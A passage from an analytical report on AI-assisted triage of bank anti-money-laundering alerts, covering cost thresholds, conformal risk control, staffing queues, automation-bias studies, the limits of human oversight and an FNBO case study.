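Suppose the bank closes 6,000 alerts automatically, and investigators miss 10% of the suspicious cases among the rest. The system misses 12 suspicious cases and the investigators miss about 19 of the other 188, or 31 in total. If investigators had reviewed everything, they would have missed 20. Automation saves 6,000 reviews, worth $300,000, and adds about 11 misses. Automation is therefore cheaper overall if each miss costs less than about $27,800.

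If each miss costs $20,000, closing 6,000 alerts saves $84,000, but closing only 4,000 saves more. When investigators miss 10% of suspicious cases, the cost rule's threshold is a 0.28% risk. The 6,000 closures average less than that, but the last 2,000 have a risk of 0.5%. Reviewing those 2,000 would cost $100,000 and catch nine of the ten suspicious cases, avoiding $180,000 in losses. The cost rule therefore applies to the riskiest alerts the system closes, which a low average can hide. The 12 misses among all 6,000 closures are also 6% of that month's suspicious alerts, a larger share than the 0.2% selective risk might suggest.

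The next table varies the assumptions. The system closes 6,000 alerts in every row, and a miss costs $20,000 unless stated otherwise. In the last two rows, the bank keeps all its investigators, so it saves nothing on reviews, but they spend more time on each remaining alert.

| Scenario | Misses, full review | Misses, automation | Cost, full review | Cost, automation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting case | 20 | 31 | $900,000 | $816,000 |
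| System misses 3 instead of 12 | 20 | 23 | $900,000 | $654,000 |
| System misses 40 | 20 | 56 | $900,000 | $1,320,000 |
| A miss costs $50,000 | 20 | 31 | $1,500,000 | $1,740,000 |
| With more time, investigators miss 3% instead of 10% | 20 | 18 | $900,000 | $853,000 |
| Overloaded investigators miss 25%, but 10% with more time | 50 | 31 | $1,500,000 | $1,116,000 |

If investigators miss the same share of cases with or without automation, automation always adds misses, because investigators would have caught most of the cases the system wrongly closed. Automation reduces misses only if investigators miss a smaller share when they have fewer alerts to review. In the starting case, their miss rate would have to fall from 10% to about 4%. The argument for automation is strongest where the existing review is poor, so a bank needs to know its investigators' miss rate before it can judge the system's.

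*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the curve. The bank can set the highest risk it will accept and close as many alerts as that allows, or set the share of alerts it wants to close and minimise the risk. A bank that starts from its staff numbers is doing the second, which puts no upper limit on the risk.

Kotte gives a test of whether a target is feasible. If a system's error rate is μ when it decides every case, and the target is α, it must withhold at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of the cases. For a system that would otherwise dismiss every alert at a base rate of 2%, a target of 0.3% gives a minimum of 1.7%, which means withholding little more than the suspicious alerts. The system in the table has to withhold nearly 40% to meet that target. Almost all of this gap arises because its scores rank the alerts imperfectly,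 so improving the scores would save more reviews than loosening the target.

### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

The curve above assumes that the bank knows which alerts are suspicious. In practice it has a sample of reference cases, and a threshold that looks safe on the sample may be too lenient for live alerts. Conformal risk control and related methods choose the threshold so that the error rate stays within a limit despite the chance involved in sampling. Jung and colleagues' version works as follows:

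1. Collect a calibration set of cases with human answers, separate from those used to build the system.
2. Choose the highest acceptable error rate, α, and the acceptable chance of exceeding it, δ.
3. Start with the strictest confidence threshold. Count the cases that pass it and the errors among them, and calculate the upper bound on the error rate at confidence 1 − δ.
4. If the bound is no higher than α, relax the threshold slightly and repeat.
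5. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate among accepted cases is at most α. This guarantee holds however bad the confidence score is, but a bad score leaves few cases above the threshold.

Jung and colleagues tested this on summaries with a target of 90% agreement with the human majority, 500 calibration cases and δ = 10%. Treating GPT-4's confidence as accurate met the target in only 42% of 1,000 random trials. Choosing GPT-4's threshold from the raw error rate, without the upper bound, met it in 47.5%. The full method, which starts with cheaper judges and passes uncertain cases to GPT-4, met it in 90.8%. It decided 55.7% of cases, slightly fewer than the 57.7% decided without the bound.

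Later work keeps the idea but tries to leave fewer cases undecided. *SCOPE* (2026) has the judge compare each pair in both orders to cancel its position bias. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets an uncertain judge search for more evidence before abstaining. In triage, the system might request the café's till records before sending the alert to an investigator.

A bank's targets are far stricter than those in this research. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than 0.31% of closures are suspicious, the bank would need about 960 closed calibration cases from the normal stream of alerts, none of them suspicious. Limiting the share of suspicious alerts that the system closes may be easier, since that needs only suspicious reference cases. With 400 of them and a limit of 1.5%, the bank can set the threshold so that the system closes at most one, because two would raise the upper bound to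 about 1.6%.

The original *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives a weaker guarantee. With k wrongly closed cases out of n, it requires (k + 1) / (n + 1) to be at most α, so the same 400 cases would allow five wrong closures instead of one. Its limit applies to the average over many possible calibration sets. If a hundred banks each drew their own 400 cases, their average miss rate would be at most 1.5%, but some banks would exceed that. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) stresses this limitation. A bank that has to answer for its own results should prefer the stricter version.

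The original method also requires that a stricter threshold never increase the loss. A stricter threshold never increases the share of suspicious alerts that the system closes, but it may increase the share of closed alerts that are suspicious, so the bank can't simply substitute one measure for the other.

### Why changing case types break the guarantee

Both guarantees depend on live alerts resembling the calibration cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states this condition as exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and live alerts together would make no statistical difference.

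Suppose that, at the chosen threshold, 0.1% of closed structuring alerts and 1% of closed trade-invoice alerts are suspicious. If 90% of closures are structuring alerts, the overall rate is 0.19%. If the bank takes on more importers and structuring alerts fall to 60% of closures, the rate rises to 0.46%, which exceeds the 0.3% limit even though the model, prompt and threshold have not changed.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, used science questions to test whether models stay within an error limit when the share of hard questions rises. They calibrated three small models to a 10% error limit on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested them on a set in which half were hard. The models exceeded the limit in 47%, 32% and 15% of trials. Using a separate threshold for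 each level of difficulty reduced these rates to 0%, 0% and 11%. The third model's scores ranked its answers too poorly for any threshold to work reliably.

Changing the prompt can degrade a system's performance as much as changing the case mix. When Salem and colleagues asked one model to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, its error rate rose from 7% to 20%. Recalibration brought the error rate back to 7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions, down from 87%. Any change of prompt therefore takes a system outside its validated quality envelope.

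Setting a separate threshold for each case type requires more data. If a bank wants 95% confidence that five case types all meet their limits at once, a simple correction is to test each at 99%. With a limit of 1.5%, each type then needs about 305 suspicious cases without an error, instead of about 200 at 95%. If a type has too few cases to set a valid threshold, the safe course is to send all its alerts to investigators.

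Adjusting the threshold as cases come in only partly solves the problem. Kotte moved calibrated systems to new datasets on which their underlying error rate was above the target. They broke the limit in 14 of 16 cases, as did a standard method that updates the threshold from feedback. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested methods on cases arranged in deliberately difficult orders. A fixed threshold broke its limit in 14 of 16 set-ups, and conformal risk control did so in four. A new method never broke the limit, but it refused to act at all in nine set-ups. Methods that adjust the threshold also need the right answer soon after each decision, and a bank rarely learns it for a closed alert.

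A model's confidence does not reveal a rise in the share of suspicious alerts if each alert looks like those the model has seen before. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), every confidence-based detector missed changes of this kind, while a simple test on the mix of predicted labels detected 95% to 99% of them.

A guarantee can also hold and still be of little use. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues, 2026) applied a related method to IBM's synthetic transactions. The method labels each transaction criminal, harmless, both or neither, and aims to include the true label for 90% of criminal and 90% of harmless transactions. Only 2,094 of the 1,237,769 test transactions were criminal, but the method labelled about 180,000 (14.6%) as criminal, and around 99% of those were harmless. It was supposed to send ambiguous cases to investigators, but it marked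 none as ambiguous. When harmless transactions outnumber criminal ones by almost 600 to 1, being wrong about 10% of them creates a queue too long for investigators to review.

### When the queue is full

A routing rule works only if investigators can keep up. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) treats the review team as a queue. If λ alerts arrive each day, the system sends a share r to people, and k investigators each handle μ a day, the queue is stable only if

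λr < kμ

In the invented month, 500 alerts arrive each working day and 40% go to people, so investigators have 200 reviews a day. If each investigator handles 20 a day, ten are not quite enough, because they have no spare capacity to clear the backlog from busy days. The better choice under the cost rule is to close only 4,000 alerts, which leaves 300 reviews a day and requires at least 16 investigators.

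When alerts keep arriving faster than investigators can review them, the backlog grows each day by the difference. Suppose eleven investigators can handle 220 alerts a day and a new monitoring rule raises the number needing review to 250. After 20 working days, 600 alerts are waiting. The backlog may not show up as late filings, because the 30-day limit for a SAR starts only once a review finds reason for suspicion.

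The same paper suggests that the system accept a higher error rate when reviewers are short, so that fewer cases go to them. This keeps the queue stable by allowing more misses, and it comes close to setting alert volumes by staffing, which the FFIEC warns against. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes a better case for considering the queue, since each new case delays the ones behind it. In its simulations with medical questions, a rule that considered the backlog did better once experts fell behind. But the system in those simulations could only accept the model's answer or add the case to the queue, and the experts were always right. A bank can also leave the alert open and review the most valuable cases first, ranked by p(1 − h)M / R.

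It also helps to decide in advance what to do when investigators have too many cases to review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum review load per person and, when the load exceeds it, slowing the work, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that an explicit cap makes managers decide openly how to handle overload. Without a cap, investigators may spend less time on each alert, and the backlog figures won't show the overload.

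The choice of investigator for each alert also matters. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024), from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, presents a method that predicts how likely each analyst is to get a case wrong. It then assigns cases to minimise the total cost of errors within each analyst's capacity. This cut the cost by 8.4% on average compared with simpler methods. However, all nine analysts were simulated, and real analysts have less predictable weaknesses.

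### Settling disputes

Investigators will sometimes disagree with the model's recommendation, and the two kinds of disagreement need different treatment. If the model recommends dismissal and the investigator wants to escalate, the alert should become a case, which adds perhaps an hour's work. If the model recommends escalation and the investigator wants to dismiss, the bank could miss a suspicious case that the system had found.

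The cost rule shows when a second review is worthwhile. At a base rate of 2%, about 10% of the alerts escalated by the full system of Torres and colleagues would be suspicious. Suppose an investigator misses 20% of suspicious alerts and correctly dismisses 90% of harmless ones. An escalated alert that this investigator dismisses still has a 2.4% chance of being suspicious, so a second review is worth about $390 and costs $50. If the second investigator would miss 70% of the suspicious alerts the first one missed, because whatever misled the first is still in the file, the review is worth about $140. When the system and the investigator both dismiss an alert, the chance falls to 0.13% and a second review is worth only about $20.

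As with reference cases, the second investigator should decide blind, and a senior investigator should settle any disagreement. The model's judgement shouldn't be used to break a tie, because it was based on the same evidence bundle and may already have misled one of the first two investigators. Customers who contest a decision have separate rights, which an internal procedure can't replace.

Banks should expect more disputes among routed alerts than among reference cases. In Jung and colleagues' study, human annotators agreed with the majority 90% of the time on comparisons the judge decided, but 82% of the time on those it declined. This is mildly encouraging, since the judge declined cases that people also found hard.

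It also helps to require better evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a system for cybersecurity alerts in which one language model proposes a classification, another challenges it and a third decides. The third model can close an alert only if it has an explanation of why the activity is harmless, or if the alert contains no sign of an attack. Failing to find other suspicious events isn't enough. By that standard, a clean history wouldn't justify dismissing the café alert, but till records that matched the deposits might.

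### From cheap checks to costly ones in sanctions screening

A cascade sends hard cases from cheap checks to more expensive ones, and usually ends with review by an investigator. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, tests the earlier steps. Screening software normally uses fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two strings are, so it tends to flag a harmless "Haven Banking Co." because "Havin Bank Limited" is on the sanctions list.

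Allen and Hatfield took 260 organisation names and 429 addresses from the US sanctions lists. They paired each one with an identical string, an unrelated string, a variant that should match and a similar string that shouldn't, giving 2,756 pairs. They used GPT-4o to help write the variants, then checked them. Eight other models, a larger and a smaller one from each of four families, scored each pair from 0 to 100.

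Compared with the best fuzzy method, after a thorough clean-up of the text, the larger models produced 92% fewer false positives and found 11% more true matches. The smaller models produced 80% fewer false positives and also found 11% more true matches. The larger models were much slower, taking an average of 180 seconds for 400 pairs, compared with about 0.007 seconds for the fuzzy methods.

The cascade accepts exact matches at once and gives every other pair a fuzzy score. It rejects pairs that score below 45, accepts those above 98 and sends the rest to a language model. This reduced the average time for the larger models from 180 to 99 seconds, or 49 seconds for the fastest of them, and accuracy hardly changed.

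Those time savings depend on the mix of cases. Half the pairs were identical or unrelated, and the time fell by about half. In live screening, where most pairs are plainly different, the faster steps might settle far more pairs. The saving was much smaller in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026), which covers rules such as the UK's Consumer Duty. A keyword check passed 89% of cases on to an LLM judge, so the expected time fell by only about 11%. The combined confidence scores were also less well calibrated than the judge's own.

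The accuracy result also needs to be tested again. Allen and Hatfield chose the limits of 45 and 98 by looking at results from their own data, so a bank would have to set its own limits and check them on new cases. They left out the names of individuals and used addresses from ten countries that write in the Roman alphabet, whereas many names on the lists come from Russian, Arabic, Chinese or Farsi. They also compared single pairs instead of screening each customer against the whole list.

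The models' scores also cluster near 0 and 100, which makes the results insensitive to the exact threshold but leaves few uncertain pairs to send to an investigator. The paper doesn't test whether a score of 95 means a 95% chance of a match.

Even if the 92% reduction carried over to live screening, investigators would still see very few true matches. Large US banks reported a median rate of one true match per 2.5 million alerts. Removing 92% of the false alerts would raise the rate to about one in 200,000.

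## What investigators add, and how their review fails

An investigator who reads only the model's rationale and the evidence bundle the model used gives the bank a second opinion on the same facts. That has some value, but investigators can add more by finding information that isn't in the bundle.

### What an investigator can find out

The café's bundle contains three cash deposits just under $10,000 and no till records. An investigator can phone the owner, who may explain that the café ran a stall at a street festival that week. The investigator can then check the festival's dates and ask branch staff whether they remember who brought the cash in. Questions to the owner have to be presented as routine account enquiries, because US law bars banks from telling customers about a SAR. An AI agent could search for the festival and draft the questions, but it can't visit the café.

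Investigators can also notice conduct that fits no known pattern. Suppose four cafés open in one street within a month, all owned by students with no savings. An experienced investigator may find this odd even if no rule covers it. The model might too, but the bank can't have tested it on a scheme nobody had thought of.

The investigator is also accountable for the decision. A manager or examiner can ask why an alert was closed, so the investigator has a reason to refuse to close one that makes no sense.

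These advantages don't make investigators more accurate overall. In Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis's data, junior investigators matched the agreed answers less often than a system that dismissed everything would have. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), on EU technology law, warns against trusting people over machines just because human flaws are familiar. The bank needs evidence that its investigators correct the model's errors, and experiments give several reasons to doubt that they do so reliably.

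### Experiments on automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. An investigator makes an error of commission by accepting a wrong dismissal of the café alert, and an error of omission by never asking about an account that the evidence-gathering agent failed to open.

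*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This comparison doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

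The effect was much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in an image, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a final answer. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The AI was right in 29 of those cases and wrong in 38, so the experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 7% of all assessments. This error can happen only when the expert is right at first and the AI is wrong, so the rate among those cases alone would be higher.

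The experiment closest to banking comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half in banking and half in human resources. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a loan or a job and chose one applicant from each pair. Some decided alone, some had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and some from a "generic" model that used both. Although the researchers told the last group that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate, they followed its advice as often as the second group followed the fair model's.

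These reviewers knew about the flaw. They earned more when the borrower they chose repaid more, and the generic lending model had been more accurate on the training data (92% against 85%). In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A bank that warns investigators about a weakness in its model therefore also has to tell them what to do about it.

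Other evidence is more encouraging. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers with no stake in the task, while the other four studies all used experts doing work like their own. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong AI advice on an easy identification task. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), crime analysts often checked AI suggestions with their traditional methods.

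A randomised trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, also found no sign that doctors simply adopted the model's content. A classifier could barely tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The help therefore did not noticeably change what doctors wrote, but this result does not show whether they would have caught a wrong summary. Trained investigators on familiar work probably do better than the mammogram readers, but results vary too much between studies for a bank to assume any particular rate.

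### Whether people with AI beat the better of the two

A bank could accept some automation bias if the investigator and model together still made fewer errors than either alone. Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, suggest this usually doesn't happen. They measure the difference as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples.

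Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Their earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), covered 370 results, mostly on older kinds of AI.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---:|---:|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

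If scores follow a bell curve, a g of +0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. A g of −0.35 means the average human-AI combination does worse than about 64% of the results from the better partner alone. The second figure in the 2026 column comes from only 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents also searched for papers and extracted the data for the 2026 review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. But the two reviews share almost no studies and agree on the direction of both effects.

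*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial in which fifty physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points above the group without it. The physicians who had the model had access to better answers than their own but made little use of them.

Whether combining people and AI improves results depends largely on which is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights the 2024 review's finding that the combination gained 0.46 when people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. A bank might therefore gain from reviewing alerts about false trade invoices, if its investigators know them better than the model does, and lose from reviewing simple structuring alerts. The 2026 review also associates better results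 with giving people and AI different sub-tasks. This finding is exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. In triage, the model could assemble the transactions while the investigator questions the customer.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) offers a less pessimistic reading of the 74 studies in the 2024 review. Only ten of them told participants the right answer after each case. When participants saw both the AI's explanations and the right answers, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (g = +0.30, though the interval includes zero). When they saw explanations but no right answers, the combination did worse (−0.31). No study varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain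 the gap.

Unfortunately, AML review resembles the second group. The model explains its recommendation, and the investigator rarely learns whether accepting it was right. A bank can use its reference cases to give investigators some feedback. It can also use those cases to compare investigators alone, the system alone and the two together. Without all three results, it can't tell whether review improves or worsens the system's judgements.

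### Whether requiring review makes a bad system acceptable

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He concludes that most evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight these policies call for. Police in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

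Green's second conclusion is that if people can't correct a faulty algorithm, requiring them to review it makes the algorithm look safe without making it safe. The requirement also shifts blame from the managers who chose the system to front-line staff who had little power over it. Green writes about government but notes that much of the argument applies elsewhere. A bank could approve a triage system with a high miss rate on the grounds that an investigator reviews every recommendation. If an investigator with 40 alerts a day, or 12 minutes for each, accepts a wrong recommendation, the bank can then blame the investigator.

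Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that the proposed human review works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

Critics of Green's first conclusion point to cases where review has worked. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites child welfare experts in the UK who corrected bad algorithmic advice. But it also reports its writers' own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. It proposes testing oversight rather than abandoning it, which is close to Green's own demand for evidence. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* also calls human oversight a necessary safeguard but criticises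 the assumptions about human judgement behind it.

Another reply is that review serves purposes besides accuracy. *Better together*, a paper on the EU's AI Act, presents human oversight as a means to fairness. A customer may reasonably want a person to consider their explanation before the bank closes their account. But this argument helps only if the reviewer has the time and authority to act on that explanation, so it doesn't answer Green's point about powerless staff.

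The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether oversight works in a given setting, and few people have checked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. A survey of AI in online investigations, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), calls human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated component". It found only one directly relevant result, a small study in which experts accepted fake threat reports as often as real ones.

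One reason for the gap is the resources that testing requires. *How to Test for Compliance* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists, which are simple but may not work, with experiments, which take far more resources. A bank is better placed than most to run the experiments, since it already has reference cases and investigators. It should count investigator review of every recommendation as a safeguard only to the extent that it has measured what those reviews catch.

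### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Suppose the model recommends dismissing a large group of alerts, and one in 200 of those recommendations is wrong. An investigator who reviews 40 a day will see about one wrong recommendation a week on average, and none in about 37% of weeks. An investigator who reviews 20 a day will see one every two weeks on average.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research finding that people get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. The mammogram readers missed many errors even though 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. If only one judgement in 200 is wrong, an investigator who accepts them all is right 99.5% of the time and may never find out about the errors.

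Careful investigators get discouraging results too. Suppose a careful investigator catches 80% of wrong dismissals and also rejects 2% of right ones. Over ten weeks and 2,000 recommendations, the investigator catches eight of the ten errors and escalates about 40 harmless alerts, so five out of six objections are unfounded. The review is still well worth doing if a miss costs $20,000, as in the earlier example, because avoiding eight misses saves $160,000 and the needless cases take about an hour each. But the investigator mostly hears about the needless cases, and may conclude that objecting less is better.

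*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested people supervising an AI agent whose work sometimes contained silent defects, meaning errors with no visible sign. Participants were often very confident after missing one, and seeing the results of the previous round did not correct this. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful for a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects on the next task, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, an investigator who catches an error may be no more alert a few hours later.

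### Designing a better review

One remedy is to have investigators record a decision before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests AI models, but it also reviews earlier research on people and reports that this step reduces their over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate the problem, since the pathologists also gave their own estimates first and still switched to the wrong side 38 times. A bank can ask anyone who changes their answer to name the evidence that changed it. Recording first decisions also lets the bank measure how often the model's advice helps or harms.

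The drawback of deciding alerts blind is that the investigator has to do the whole analysis, so the bank loses most of the time it hoped to save. Blind review makes sense for the riskiest alerts and a random sample of the others, but the sample will contain few of the model's errors. If an investigator decides 20 of the week's 200 alerts blind, those 20 will include a wrong recommendation about once every ten weeks.

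A less demanding option is to show the evidence against the recommendation first. The triage design of Torres and colleagues already lists this evidence. None of these studies directly tested showing it first, but research on explanations suggests that this order will help only if investigators can check the evidence easily. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task from scratch. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. Each item on the list should therefore link to the original record.

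Correcting the model should also take no more work than agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. Many case systems probably have this problem, because an investigator can accept a dismissal with one click but has to write a paragraph to escalate. Asking for one sentence of reasons for either decision would remove the difference.

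A more direct check is to plant known errors in the queue and count how many each investigator catches. Two recent studies used this method on AI reviewers rather than people. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted single wrong figures in financial briefs, such as transposed digits or another company's number, and measured checking effort by how often the AI reviewer looked up the source. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst 30. Seven errors went undetected by every system, and in all seven Litvak had deleted something from the paper.

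A bank should therefore plant omissions as well as wrong statements, for example by removing a transfer from the bundle to see whether the investigator asks about it. Litvak also cautions that nobody knows whether planted errors resemble those in real papers. If the planted errors are mostly wrong totals, investigators may learn to check totals and still accept bad reasoning. The bank can reduce this risk by copying real mistakes it found at the release gate or in later reviews. It should plant errors only in closed or constructed cases, so that they never determine the outcome of a live case. It should also include some correct recommendations to see how often investigators reject them.

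With one planted error a day, an investigator will see about six errors a week instead of one. After 60 planted errors, a catch rate of 80% has a 95% interval of about 68% to 88%, which is precise enough to spot a serious problem but not to rank investigators who perform similarly. If investigators learn the right answer straight away, planting errors also provides the feedback that Berger and colleagues found missing from most studies. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that a planted error may raise attention for only the next alert or so, so the main benefit is probably measuring how many errors investigators catch.

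Caseload limits address a different cause of poor review. People skip independent checks more often when they have a lot to think about, according to research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make experts follow wrong advice more often, but when they did follow it, their estimates were further from the truth than without time pressure. Even tests with real analysts may understate the pressure of live work. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), a fraud analyst found the experiment much less stressful than live work because there were far fewer transactions to review in the time available.

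These studies give no figure for the right caseload. A bank can estimate its own by comparing investigators' catch rates on planted errors at different daily volumes, then setting the limit below the volume at which those rates start to fall. The choice of system also affects the load. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. On 10,000 alerts, that would be a difference of 960 reviews.

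The model could also withhold its recommendation when its confidence is low. In a study with clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), this reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, which would be a poor trade for a bank. Investigators might, for instance, take a missing recommendation to mean that the model found nothing. The case screen should show why there is no recommendation, and the bank should test these alerts separately.

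Investigators can also lose the skill they need to disagree with the model. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) compares them to pilots, who must regularly fly without autopilot. It recommends that reviewers have structured practice without the system and demonstrate that they can override it. Investigators would get that practice by deciding a sample of alerts without seeing the model's judgement.

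### Why the override rate is a poor test

The override rate is the share of recommendations that investigators reject. Banks can track it easily, but it depends on the system's error rate as well as the quality of review. The table shows four invented combinations of the two, each with 10,000 recommendations.

| Investigators and system | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Errors caught | Right answers reversed | Errors left |
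|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful, strong system | 50 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Inattentive, strong system | 50 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 110 |
| Moderately careful, weak system | 1,000 | 600 | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Distrustful, strong system | 50 | 600 | 40 | 560 | 570 |

The first two groups of investigators both override 0.6% of recommendations, but one catches 80% of the errors and the other catches none. The last two groups both override 6%. One greatly improves a weak system, while the other makes a strong system much worse if both kinds of error count equally. These distrustful investigators may still save the bank money if their 560 wrong reversals are needless escalations and the 40 errors they catch are misses.

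If a system is wrong 0.5% of the time, a perfect investigator agrees with it 99.5% of the time. Green notes that some official guidance nevertheless treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the decision is really automated, which also matters for customers' legal rights. A target of 5% overrides would force the same investigator to reverse at least 450 correct answers in every 10,000 cases. Green thinks a system that needs many overrides needs fixing or replacing.

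Frequent overrides don't guarantee better decisions in practice either. In an early note on the experiment with HR and banking professionals, the EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the participants largely ignored the AI's advice but still discriminated because of their own preferences. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

The override rate is more useful for finding questions to ask. If the bank assigns alerts at random and one investigator overrides 0.1% of recommendations while a colleague overrides 3%, at least one of them is probably making avoidable errors. To check, another investigator can blindly decide a sample of alerts from each, including some where they accepted the recommendation and some where they rejected it. The bank should also count overrides separately by direction, because mistakes in the two directions have such different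 consequences.

### Faster research at First National Bank of Omaha

First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), which has $34.6 billion in assets, says its AI agents halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, *American Banker*, June 2026). The supplier, Nasdaq Verafin, describes two agents in its case study, *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*. One handles sanctions alerts and the other handles enhanced due diligence, the closer review of high-risk customers. Verafin also reports a 50% time saving and says the bank can redirect up to 50% more investigator capacity to deeper analysis.

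The size of the saving is plausible for this kind of work. FNBO's BSA/AML officer, David Dawson, says investigators used to gather information by hand from several systems, which gave them inconsistent starting points. *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime*, by the consultancy McKinsey, puts the productivity gain from AI that supports investigators at only 15% to 20%. Halving research time is compatible with that figure if research takes up between a quarter and a third of an investigator's time, because overall output would then rise by about 15% to 20%.

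Investigators who spend less time on research reach a decision sooner but don't necessarily make a better one, because they could save time by collecting records faster or by checking them less. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who caught a defect tended to have spent longer on the task. The quality of decisions at FNBO could rise if investigators use the time they save to call customers and follow up unfamiliar patterns, but it could fall if they use it to clear more alerts.

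The public claims about quality are hard to assess. On supplier Nasdaq Verafin's product page, *Agentic AI Workforce*, Dawson says that documentation is now consistent and that in quality assurance the agents "identify 100% of cases requiring further review". Dawson doesn't say how many cases there were, and if there were 30, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10%. Dawson also doesn't give a false positive rate, which matters because an agent that sent every case for further review would also identify 100% of the cases requiring it.

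FNBO also uses a fraud tool from another supplier, Pindrop. *How Fraud Assist Brought AI Efficiency to FNBO's Fraud Case Investigation*, published by Pindrop, reports that investigations became 35% to 40% faster, with a "50% lift in decision accuracy". If that means accuracy rose by half, it can't have been above 67% before.

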